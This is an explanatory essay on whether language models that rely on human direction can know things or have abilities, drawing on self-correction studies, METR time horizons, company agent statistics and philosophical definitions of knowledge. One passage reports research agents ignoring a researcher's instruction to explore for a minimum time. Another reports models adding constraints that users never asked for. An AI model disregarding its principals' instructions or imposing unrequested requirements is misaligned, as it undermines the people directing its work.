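# Whether language models that need human direction can be said to know things or have abilities

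## What is being asked, and in what terms?

Large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are computer programs that continue whatever text they receive, one small piece at a time. They answer exam questions, write software and have recently contributed to research mathematics, usually with a person who sets the task, words the request, points out mistakes or checks the result. Here, "human direction" means everything a person contributes in this way while a model works. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether a system that depends on human direction can know anything or have abilities of its own.

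Suppose someone gives a model a four-step arithmetic problem. The model writes out its working, makes a mistake in the second step and gets the wrong total. The person types "check the second step", and the model redoes the step and gets the right total. Did the model know the answer, and could it do the problem?

Experiments close to this case give mixed evidence. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, collected worked answers by Google's PaLM 2 model to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects. For wrong answers, their software cut the working off before the first faulty step, drew up to eight new versions of that step until one differed from the original, and let the model carry on from there. The model received no hint in words. This corrected between 18 and 44 per cent of the wrong answers, depending on the puzzle,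 compared with 5 to 22 per cent when the step was chosen at random, so knowing where the error lay helped considerably. But models were poor at finding it. GPT-4, the best of the five tested, located the first mistake about 53 per cent of the time. Those models are old now, but *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports the same weakness in later ones, even when they are given a correct solution.

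In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. Fourteen open-source models, none trained to reason at length, often corrected an error that appeared to be the user's but let the same error stand when it appeared to be their own. This "blind spot", measured as one minus the ratio of the two success rates, averaged 64.5 per cent. A model would get that score if it corrected 80 per cent of the user's errors and 28.4 per cent of its own. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent. "Wait" gives no information about where the error is or what the right answer is, so in those cases the model must already have had the means of correction. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) accordingly describes the capability as latent but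 suppressed. That description fits planted errors better than errors the models made themselves. When Tsui presented the models' own errors as the user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent, and they may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest.

### The sceptical argument

A sceptic who looks at the arithmetic case will say that the person did the part that mattered. Generalised, the thought becomes an argument:

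1. Whoever knows something, or has an ability, can use it unaided.
2. Language models cannot complete tasks unaided.
3. So language models neither know things nor have abilities.

Premise 1 is a philosophical claim about what knowledge and ability are. Whether it is true depends on how well it fits the people everyone agrees to call knowledgeable or able, and on which theory of ability is right, so no experiment on a model could settle it. Premise 2 is an empirical claim that researchers can test by measuring how much work a system finishes alone, and the answer may change with the next model.

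A claim close to premise 2 already appears in the philosophical literature. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe Leonard Dung's proposal to assess agency along several dimensions. Under this proposal, language models score low on autonomy because they need prompts from outside. Since the proposal is about agency, one would still need premise 1 to conclude that language models lack knowledge.

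The argument depends on what "unaided" means. If any outside input counts as aid, premise 2 is true of every language model by construction, but premise 1 looks false, since a person who names the capital of France when asked has also waited for an input. If only hints and corrections count as aid, premise 1 is easier to believe, but a single task that a model finishes without hints is enough to refute premise 2 as a general claim. The sceptic needs one reading on which both premises hold. The argument's scope also depends on the task, since a model that fails at research mathematics without help might still name capitals without help, in which case the argument would apply only to its mathematics.

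### Why a model produces nothing until it has an input

A language model is a neural network, which consists of a large set of numbers called weights and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, the network computes a probability for every token that might come next, written $P(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})$. In Millière and Buckner's example, the most probable continuation of "To be or not to" might be "be". The software picks a token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the network again, repeating this until the answer is complete. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights over millions or billions of examples to improve the predictions.

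A language model computes nothing until it receives a sequence to continue. Between requests, the network is stored like any other file. But the input can come from a timer, a sensor or another program instead of a person, so the model's need for input supports scepticism about its knowledge or abilities less than it may seem to.

How carefully someone has to word a request depends on how the model was trained. A base model, which has only been trained to predict text, is good at continuing a passage plausibly but unreliable at following instructions. It may respond to a question with more questions. Companies turn it into a chatbot by training it further on examples of requests and good responses, and then on people's rankings of its answers. The chatbot may then handle a plainly worded request that would have needed ingenious phrasing with the base model.

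### Kinds of human direction

People contribute much more than an input, and a recent episode in mathematics shows how varied their contributions are. In *Claude's Cycles*, the computer scientist Donald Knuth (2026) describes how a problem he had worked on for several weeks was partly solved with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The problem concerns a network of m³ points with three arrows leaving each point. The task is to find a recipe, valid for every m above 2, for dividing the arrows into three closed tours that each visit every point exactly once. Knuth's friend Filip Stappers gave the problem to Claude, and about an hour later, on the thirty-first recorded attempt, Claude produced a program that worked for odd m.

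The table lists the kinds of direction, roughly in order of how much of the answer the person contributes. Where Knuth's story has no example, the table uses one from *Position* (Emami, Willard and colleagues, 2026), which describes a complexity theorist writing up a theorem with Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

| Kind of direction | Example |
|---|---|
| Starting the system | Someone opens a session and enters any text at all |
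| Choosing the task | Stappers decided to try Knuth's open problem |
| Wording the task | He used Knuth's exact mathematical statement |
| Splitting it into steps | The complexity theorist had Gemini plan and draft the paper, then expand the proofs, over eight prompts |
| Keeping the work on course | Stappers restarted Claude after errors and kept reminding it to record its progress |
| Checking | He ran the finished program for every odd m from 3 to 101 |
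| Hinting | For even m, he suggested an existing solver, after which solutions to particular cases came within seconds |
| Correcting | The complexity theorist put right a false assumption in a lemma |
| Supplying the answer | Knuth himself wrote the proof that Claude's construction always works |

Emami and colleagues classify the same feedback differently, by whether it evaluates, guides or corrects, whether it addresses the whole output or a single step, and whether it comes before, during or after the work. The timing matters for the sceptical argument. Stappers's test of the finished program gave other people a reason to trust it but didn't change the program. A model whose output needs checking may therefore have already completed the task. But if a person looked through fifty outputs and kept the one that worked, that choice would be part of how the answer was produced.

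"Check the second step" counts as a hint. It leaves the arithmetic to the model but tells it where to look, which the models that Tyen and colleagues tested had trouble working out for themselves.

A later episode in Knuth's story involved much less direction. Another friend, Ho Boon Suan, had used a model to generate a program for even m, and he asked a later model, GPT-5.4 Pro, to prove that the program always works. It produced a 14-page paper that Knuth judged apparently flawless and Ho did not have to edit. Ho called it "entirely the machine's doing", though he had chosen and worded the task and supplied both the program and a link to Knuth's note. Premise 2 is consistent with this example if those contributions count as aid, but not if only hints and corrections do. Other research collaborations are more mixed. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and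 colleagues, 2025) presents four new mathematical results from work with the model, and records both where it saved experts time and where human input was still key.

### Knowing, being able and understanding

The question "does it really know?" mixes together several things, and even a person can have one without another. Propositional knowledge is knowing that something is the case, for instance that Paris is the capital of France. Know-how is knowing how to do something, such as swim or prove a theorem. Ability is what one can do. It differs from know-how, since a pianist with a broken arm knows how to play a sonata that she cannot play at present, and a baby can digest milk without knowing how to. Understanding is harder to define, but it usually means grasping how things in some area are related, well enough to explain them and deal with new cases.

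In the arithmetic case, the successful second attempt is fair evidence that the model can carry out the step, but weak evidence that it knew the total beforehand. If a schoolchild writes down a wrong total and believes it is right, she does not know the correct total, even if she could have worked it out quickly.

The four sometimes separate in language models in ways they rarely do in people. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Mancoridis and colleagues in which models correctly defined an ABAB rhyme scheme but then failed to apply it. A correct definition would be good evidence of the skill in a person, but with a model one has to test for each. Opinion divides most over understanding. In a 2022 survey that the paper also cites, about half of the researchers in language processing agreed that a model trained only on text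 could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### Competence and performance

A system's performance is what it does on one occasion, and its competence is what it has the capacity to do. Cognitive scientists took this distinction from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who drew it in 1965. Either can occur without the other. An anxious student may fail an exam despite knowing the material, and a student who doesn't know it may pass by cheating.

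Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* that researchers testing language models remember that a student can pass by cheating but forget that a competent student can fail from anxiety. They also address the objection that, if competence means inner knowledge, calling a model competent assumes what sceptics deny. They therefore define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Neither definition mentions knowledge, so sceptics and believers can discuss the same experiment.

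Someone may fail a test for reasons other than lacking the ability being tested. For example, a student may be unable to solve a problem in her head but solve it at once with pen and paper. For models, a common reason is the demands of the test itself. If a model is asked to answer 1 or 2 to show which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", it has to understand a question about sentences as well as tell good grammar from bad. Comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the two sentences avoids this extra demand. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found that more demanding tests gave lower scores for analogies, reflective reasoning, word prediction and grammar. The gap was wider in models with fewer parameters (weights) and less training data.

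Perhaps a model's competence is what its probabilities contain. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests that this is a natural way to apply the term, with the model's answer to a prompt as its performance, but grants that researchers dispute whether the distinction is useful for AI. The suggestion works well for grammar, where a test can compare the probabilities of two short sentences, but it is less clear how to apply it to a proof that a model could write in many different ways.

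The sceptic and the believer disagree about whether a person who types "check the second step" is more like someone handing a student a pen or passing her a crib sheet. Millière and Rathkopf's definition of competence does not settle this, because it refers to ideal conditions without saying whether they can include a helper who has already spotted the mistake. If any help at all could count as ideal, a model would need very little ability to qualify as competent.

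### The network, the scaffold and the pair

The word "it" is also ambiguous. When someone says that Claude found the construction for odd m, "Claude" could mean the trained network alone or the network together with the software around it. The network only turns text into probabilities, but Claude's search involved running dozens of programs and reading their results, so other software had to run them. Engineers call such software a scaffold, or a harness. It feeds the network its inputs, gives it tools and passes on its outputs. van Duijn and colleagues write "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness", and call the harness an automatic prompt engineer because it takes over work that a person would otherwise do by hand. They mention the cooperative card game Hanabi, in which added steps for reasoning and verification turned failed coordination into reasonable play. The network with its scaffold has the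 ability to play the game, even if the network alone lacks it.

Some philosophers define the human mind just as broadly. Andy Clark and David Chalmers consider a notebook that someone reliably consults to be part of that person's thinking, and van Duijn and colleagues compare the scaffold's stored notes to such a notebook.

The third candidate is the person and the model together. Emami and colleagues argue that studies of AI in science should take this pair as their unit. In their account, the complexity theorist supplied missing context and corrected the lemma, and they judge that without such expertise the same procedure would probably have failed or produced a misleading paper. The pair is a sensible unit for studying scientific work, but its success does not show what the model can do.

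Whether premise 2 of the sceptical argument is true depends on the subject. It is true of the bare network for any task that includes running a program. It is true of the network with its scaffold for some tasks but not others. It hardly makes sense when applied to the pair, which already includes the person whose help the argument counts against the model. A scaffold can also supply some hints instead of a person. It could add Tsui's "Wait" after every answer without a person involved, and any correction that followed would be the work of the network and its scaffold. "Check the second step" is harder to automate, because someone or something first has to find out that the mistake is in the second step.

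## How much human direction do current language models need?

The simplest way to test premise 2, the claim that language models cannot complete tasks unaided, is to give a model a task and leave it alone. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, does this with more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it gives an agent (a model whose scaffold lets it take many steps in a row) instructions, tools and a computer environment. The agent then works without hints or corrections until it finishes or reaches a limit on time or text. METR runs each task six times.

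### Time horizons

METR sums up the results as a "time horizon", a measure its researchers introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It rates a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. A model with a 50 per cent time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take such a person two hours. This doesn't mean the model can work alone for two hours, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

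To calculate the horizon, METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and averages their times. For each model it then fits a curve that relates the probability of success to the human time $t$:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

The 50 per cent horizon, $h$, is the task length at which the probability of success is one half, and $\beta$ determines how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026) shows in a note on its statistical model that the 80 per cent horizon on the same curve is $h(1/4)^{1/\beta}$.

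How long a task a model can do alone depends heavily on how often it is expected to succeed. For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate and 27 minutes at 80 per cent, on an older set of tasks. Extending the same curve to 90 per cent gives about 7 minutes.

The 2025 paper estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, but a correction in March later changed some of the underlying values. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists 50 per cent horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The 12-hour estimate is rough, with a confidence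 interval from 5 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks. The GPT-5 estimate is more certain because METR still had many tasks that were too hard for that model.

METR could establish only that the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours and says that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

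An agent with a 50 per cent success rate overall can still be reliable on some tasks. METR found that, of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, never on another third, and sometimes on the rest. The agent had no hints, so its reliable successes refute premise 2 if only hints and corrections count as aid.

METR's results don't refute premise 2 if choosing and wording the task also count as human direction, because METR's staff do both with unusual care. They make each task self-contained, with a clear test of success, and they adjust the scaffold beforehand using a separate set of tasks. Most jobs are less tidy, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and scored much lower when it judged their work as a whole instead of using an automatic test.

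### Success rates inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how their own researchers use agents, and these figures reflect ordinary work more closely. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does clearly specified research work under human direction, including work that would take a skilled person several days. People still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or deploy a system. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

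People also gave direction after a task had begun. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI system to classify the outcomes and left out the uncertain ones.

In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gave newer figures, this time for tasks that agents completed on their own. From March to October, estimated success rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. These are shares of all the tasks counted, whereas September's figure for interventions was a share of the successes only, so the difference between them doesn't show how much less help the agents needed.

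The success rate also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded alone 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35 per cent at launching them and 25 per cent at writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents struggled with research judgement and planning experiments, and that work that looked finished could contain mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct. In such cases a person has to check the result even if nobody stepped in while the agent worked.

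According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that part of the rise may come from a change in which tasks its researchers give to agents. This could distort the success rate upward if researchers stop assigning tasks they have learned agents do badly, or downward if they come to trust agents with harder work. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) make a related point in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* about Anthropic's published measure of the longest tasks that succeed in real user sessions. Users choose tasks that suit the model, correct its output and solve parts of the problem themselves, so the measure reflects the person and the model together.

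The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the companies' figures show that the benchmarks are badly misleading. He estimates from those figures that agents reach 80 per cent success on real internal tasks of only about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. On METR's tasks, the 80 per cent horizon of Claude Mythos Preview was about four hours. Naam's estimate for OpenAI includes an adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. Some of the gap also arises because METR's times are those of skilled people who are new to the project, and a company's own staff, who know the code, would often need much less time. But Naam argues that familiarity accounts for a factor of ten at most, while he puts the gap between benchmark-based estimates for today's models and the companies' figures at more than thirtyfold.

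Anthropic has released less detailed figures than OpenAI, as Naam complains, but METR spent August to October examining its internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), staff told METR that research advances mainly through AI assistance rather than fully autonomous work, though there were signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster in October. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into them and because a gain for one person doesn't speed up the whole company equally. It still concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and attributed some 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI use, with wide uncertainty. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic removed most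 of the evidence that METR considered most useful. If METR is right, a model can contribute a great deal to research while people still direct it.

### What happens when agents do research alone

Most of these tasks have an answer that someone can recognise fairly quickly. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried a harder kind. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and had an agent investigate each question and write its own paper. One question was about the personas of language models and how far people can control them. The other was about models that work on tables, and how to detect when new data differ from the kind of data the model was built for. Neither paper was public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. The researchers who wrote the two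 papers worded the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and graded the results as they would a conference submission.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further computing power for experiments. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults in the machines they rented, ran hundreds of experiments, and produced complete papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators who predicted the outcome wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. People intervened three times, to patch a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable rewrite of the drafts.

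The original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa, who reviewed the paper on personas, called the experiments and choices of method "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the other, objected that the agent had tested a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work. Both reviewers also found the writing very hard to follow.

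Yet the agents had started from hypotheses much like those of the original authors. They went wrong by abandoning these hypotheses after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. Kirgis and colleagues had seen the same haste in trial runs and had told the agents to explore for a minimum time, but the agents still rushed. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

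The agents also had a second copy of the model review their drafts, and it never accepted one in some fifteen rounds of revision. The reviewer raised many of the objections that Africa and Nguyen later raised, but listed the serious ones among minor complaints. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but they needed to redesign the experiments. Unlike the model in the arithmetic case, these agents already had a list of their mistakes, and would have needed someone to tell them which ones were fatal. The reviewer may have been less perceptive than it looks, since it might have rejected a good paper too, and the experiment did not include one.

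The study shows what the agents failed to do alone, but not how much direction they would have needed to succeed. A single remark on the first day, such as "your test is too small to rule this out", might have been enough, or they might have needed an experienced supervisor throughout. The study included only two papers, and the reviewers, who had their own preferred approach to each question, knew that an AI system had written them. Kirgis and colleagues saw nearly all the same failures when they repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold, which makes the original scaffold a less likely cause.

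Agents working alone have done somewhat better when they only had to improve a single number. METR asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model, starting from a version that volunteers had already optimised heavily. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports that the best results were improvements of about 1.5 per cent from Claude Opus 4.8 and 1 per cent from GPT-5.5. These gains are small, but METR estimated that a person would need roughly 16 hours to achieve each per cent.

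### Who sets the goals in joint work

Outside such tests, people rarely leave a model alone for days. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) examines what people and models each contribute to ordinary conversations. It splits a goal into an outcome, such as an itinerary for a day in Manhattan, and requirements that can be checked separately, such as a rest stop after lunch. Language models then label each contribution as shaping the goal or carrying it out, and trace which contributions led to which requirements. Manual checks on a sample found the labels over 90 per cent accurate.

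In 638 conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning, people did 75 to 89 per cent of the goal-shaping, and models did 96 to 99 per cent of the execution. The models' share of the goal-shaping grew as the goals became more specific. They rarely influenced the overall outcome but often added technical constraints or correctness checks that users hadn't mentioned. In data analysis, they eventually introduced more requirements than the users did. Some of the models' influence was indirect, as when a user saw a draft and realised that something was missing.

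Kim and colleagues found that models acting more independently did less of the goal-setting. In a separate collection of logs from autonomous agents, the agents introduced 5 to 18 per cent of the requirements, depending on the task, compared with 33 to 47 per cent for the chatbots. Most of the identifiable models in both collections date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact shares may be out of date.

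An earlier classroom study, *Human-AI collaboration or obedient and often clueless AI in instruct, serve, repeat* (Saqr, Misiejuk and López-Pernas, 2025), found a similar division of labour. It examined how students used language models to generate data about networks, such as trade between countries. The students mostly gave orders and seldom negotiated. The researchers labelled 249 prompts as instructions, 239 as specifications, and 57 as disagreements with the model's output or requests to revise it.

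However, these studies record who supplied the goals, not whether the model could have supplied them. When someone asks a model for help with a holiday, for example, it should follow her preferences rather than substitute others. Similarly, a researcher may intervene because the agent is stuck, but also because she is impatient or has changed her mind about what she wants.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Takes the Lead?*, used a simple maze game to distinguish between needing help and using it. A model and a person each had a figure in the maze, and the pair won as soon as either figure reached the target. On each turn, the model could move its own figure or pass the move to the person. Three of the four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, could solve nearly every maze alone. They still passed the first move to the person about 80 per cent of the time when the person's figure was closer,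 and almost never when it wasn't. The fourth, Command R, solved only 22 per cent of the mazes alone. It also often passed moves to the person, but whose figure was closer made little difference.

Someone who counted only how often each model consulted the person could therefore mistake good teamwork for incapacity. Finding out whether a model needs help requires observing it without any. The experiment was small, and all four human players had co-written the paper, but it illustrates why OpenAI's intervention figure is weaker evidence for premise 2 than it first appears.

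### Which direction models still need

On that test, current models need no hints or corrections for many well-specified software tasks, including some that take a skilled person hours. They often need them for longer or less tidy work. In October, for example, agents working alone still failed to complete about two thirds of the four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI. More kinds of work need checking, because a person who relies on an agent's work usually can't tell in advance which results are faulty. In open-ended research, the best evidence suggests that models still need someone to judge which ideas deserve a proper test, which criticisms are serious and when to start again.

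It is less clear whether models need people to choose the tasks. People nearly always choose them, but they would have reason to do so even if a model could choose well, since the work is meant to serve their purposes. The people who built OpenAI's latest models credited humans with nearly all the central ideas. But Infobae reports that some researchers developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One researcher said that his idea had worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

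Whether Premise 2 is true therefore depends on the task, the model and how reliable the model has to be, and the answer can change within months. At OpenAI, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed alone doubled between March and October. A sceptic can accept this and say that the agents gained some abilities over the summer, but she can no longer cite a general inability to work unaided as proof that language models have no abilities.

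## Do language models meet the standard definitions of knowledge?

According to premise 1 of the sceptical argument, whoever knows something can use that knowledge unaided. If so, one might expect philosophers' definitions of knowledge to include this requirement. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) adapts five common definitions to language models. All five concern propositional knowledge, and none mentions working unaided, but they set other conditions that a model could fail.

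### True belief that fits with other beliefs

The philosopher Crispin Sartwell proposed the simplest definition in 1992, arguing that knowledge is just true belief. Mary may believe that Hamburg is the capital of Germany, but she can't know it, because it is false. The obvious objection is that a lucky guess can be true without being knowledge. Sartwell replies that a guess isn't a belief, since beliefs form coherent systems.

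For a language model, Fierro and colleagues treat high confidence in a proposition, compared with its alternatives, as belief. They then add a requirement of coherence. A model knows that p if p is true and the model

1. believes p,
2. believes everything that follows logically from p, and
3. believes nothing that implies that p is false.

To test this, one would ask the model about p and a good sample of its consequences. Most studies ask only about p. They take facts from a database, have the model complete a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is", and credit it with knowledge if it gives the right word, even though it may give a different answer when the sentence is reworded.

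The second condition is too strict even for people. Under it, nobody could know the axioms of arithmetic without believing every theorem that can be proved from them. Sartwell, whom Fierro and colleagues quote, makes the much weaker claim that nobody can believe Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes) without having some related beliefs. A model could meet that requirement while missing many consequences of what it believes.

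### Justified true belief

The idea that knowledge also requires justification goes back at least to Plato. Mary knows that there are five oranges on the table if there are five, she thinks so, and she has counted them. Fierro and colleagues adapt this by requiring that the model's belief, or how it reached that belief, be partly interpretable. There must be some rationale for it, which the model or a researcher may produce afterwards. A researcher might trace the answer to a passage in the training data, or the model might write out its reasoning or cite a source.

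Explaining how a model produced an answer doesn't show that the model has a reason for it. A researcher who traces an answer to a particular web page might discover that the model was guessing. Written reasoning looks more like a justification, but Millière and Buckner report evidence that the validity of a model's written steps can have surprisingly little to do with whether its final answer is correct.

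The definition of knowledge as justified true belief also has a problem unrelated to models. Edmund Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) describes cases that meet the definition but don't seem to be knowledge. In one of them, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job, and he has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he knows neither fact. His conclusion is true and he has good reason to believe it, but he doesn't know it, because he is right only by luck.

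A language model could be in the same position. Suppose a company's spreadsheet mistakenly lists last year's sales as this year's, and the two figures happen to be identical. A model that reads the spreadsheet and reports this year's sales will give a true answer from a normally reliable source, but it won't know the figure, just as Smith doesn't know about the coins.

Fierro and colleagues attribute the justified-true-belief definition to Robert Nozick and present Gettier's paper as a challenge to him. This is a mistake. Gettier wrote long before Nozick (1981), in *Philosophical Explanations*, set out a theory that was meant to avoid Gettier's problem. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on *Philosophical Explanations* gives Nozick's conditions for a person S to know that p:

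1. p is true.
2. S believes that p.
3. If p were not true, S would not believe it.
4. If p were true, S would believe it.

The last two conditions replace justification. Smith does not meet the third, because he would have held the same belief even with nine coins in his own pocket.

Nozick's actual theory is easier to apply to language models than the one Fierro and colleagues attribute to him. He describes a belief as connected to a fact by intermediate links, which can sometimes produce the belief without the fact. For a language model, the links include the people who wrote the training text. If platypuses were not mammals, zoologists would presumably have written something else, and training would have given the model a different answer. The model does worse with facts that change. Even if it correctly names a footballer's current club, it would have named the same club if he had moved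 last week. A search tool could fix this. The network and its scaffold would then know something the network alone doesn't.

### Knowledge as a basic state

Timothy Williamson thinks the search for a definition is misguided because knowledge can't be broken down into belief plus something else. He instead explains belief in terms of knowledge, so that to believe something is, roughly, to treat it as if one knew it. Fierro and colleagues turn this into the condition that a model must include a proposition in its "knowledge bank" to know it. In the most extreme version, the model is its own bank and knows whatever it outputs. A more interesting possibility is that models develop a separate component for storing knowledge, but in 2024 Fierro and colleagues knew of nobody who had found one.

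The extreme version differs greatly from Williamson's view. Fierro and colleagues call him a relativist about truth, and in their logical appendix they drop the principle that one can know only truths. Williamson accepts that principle, so on his view, a model that names Hamburg as the capital of Germany doesn't know that Hamburg is the capital.

He also argues for treating knowledge as a state of its own because it explains some behaviour better than true belief does. In his example, a burglar spends all night ransacking a house because he knows there is a diamond in it. If he had merely had a true belief that it was there, he might have come across misleading evidence during the search and given up. One could test a model in a similar way by giving it misleading reasons to doubt a true answer. Holding firm would be some evidence of knowledge, as long as the model also gave up false answers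 when it had good reasons to.

### Intellectual virtue

Linda Zagzebski defines knowledge as belief that arises from acts of intellectual virtue. A person performs an act of virtue when they do what a virtuous person would do and succeed because of it. She illustrates the second part with a judge who follows an impeccable procedure but convicts an innocent man because of fabricated evidence. Someone then secretly swaps the prisoner for the real killer, so the judge sentences the right man. The judge acted well, but he sentenced the right man because of the swap, so this was not an act of virtue.

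In the version for language models, p must be true, the model must believe it, and the cause of the belief must be "motivated only by truthfulness". This is stricter than Zagzebski's view that intellectual virtues aim especially at truth. A doctor who makes a careful diagnosis partly to help her patient surely still knows what is wrong with him. The word "only" would also exclude most chatbots, since companies train them to be helpful and harmless as well as honest.

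Testing for virtue is an open problem. Fierro and colleagues suggest checking whether the model internally distinguishes reliable training data from unreliable data, or whether it uses one mechanism to recall facts and another to guess. They also mention a study that discarded any question the model answered correctly without a crucial part of the input, because such answers must have been guesses.

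Other virtue theorists don't require good motives. Ernest Sosa defines an intellectual virtue as a quality that helps to maximise one's surplus of truth over error. A model that is reliably right about zoology could have such a quality without having any motives, so it could meet Sosa's condition much more easily than Zagzebski's.

### Correct predictions

The last definition resembles the first but is less demanding. A model knows that p if p is true, the model believes it, and it probably also has true beliefs about the relevant things that follow from p. For example, a model edited to place Lionel Messi in a new team should also get his new league and country of residence right. Fierro and colleagues suggest 95 per cent as a threshold for "probably", and they think this definition fits current AI research best.

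Deciding which consequences are relevant is difficult. Whether platypuses lay eggs matters to someone running a zoo but not to someone filing books about animals. A model might therefore know that platypuses are mammals for one purpose and not for another.

Fierro and colleagues take this definition from J. L. Austin's essay "Other Minds", but Austin was asking when a speaker is entitled to say "I know". He compared saying it to making a promise, because in both cases the speaker gives others their word. He even warned against treating ordinary statements as predictions that the future can always refute. If a bird that we have properly identified as a goldfinch later explodes or quotes Virginia Woolf, he wrote, we don't know what to say, but we don't say that we were wrong to call it a goldfinch. The definition may still be useful, but it needs a defence other than Austin's essay.

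### What Llama-3 knows about the platypus

To compare the definitions, Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, some questions about platypuses. The model said that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. The table gives the result for each definition. Fierro and colleagues work through coherence, justification and prediction themselves, and the other two entries follow from their general remarks.

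| Definition | Does Llama-3 know that platypuses are mammals? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| True belief that fits with other beliefs | No | If platypuses lay eggs and mammals don't, platypuses aren't mammals |
| Justified true belief | Yes | When told to explain step by step, it gave correct reasons |
| Basic state | Yes, if a model knows whatever it outputs | It stated that platypuses are mammals |
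| Intellectual virtue | Unclear | Nobody has established what caused the answer |
| Correct predictions | Yes | What it said about mammals is true in most cases |

The "no" is less certain than it looks. People often say that birds fly even though they know penguins don't, because such generalisations allow exceptions. "Mammals do not lay eggs" may be another such generalisation. In its step-by-step explanation, Llama-3 wrote that platypuses lay eggs, unlike *most* other mammals, which suggests that it treated them as an exception. But when asked what a mammal is, it had listed live birth as a key characteristic. A follow-up question such as "Are there any mammals that lay eggs?" would have helped to settle whether the model's beliefs conflict.

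### What philosophers and computer scientists think

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, including about 53 philosophers and 38 computer scientists. The two groups disagreed about whether language models know things, as the table shows. The remaining respondents were undecided, found the question unclear, or gave some other answer.

| Question | Philosophers: yes | Philosophers: no | Computer scientists: yes | Computer scientists: no |
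|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do language models have knowledge now? | 11% | 54% | 34% | 31% |
| Can they have knowledge in theory? | 24% | 33% | 55% | 21% |

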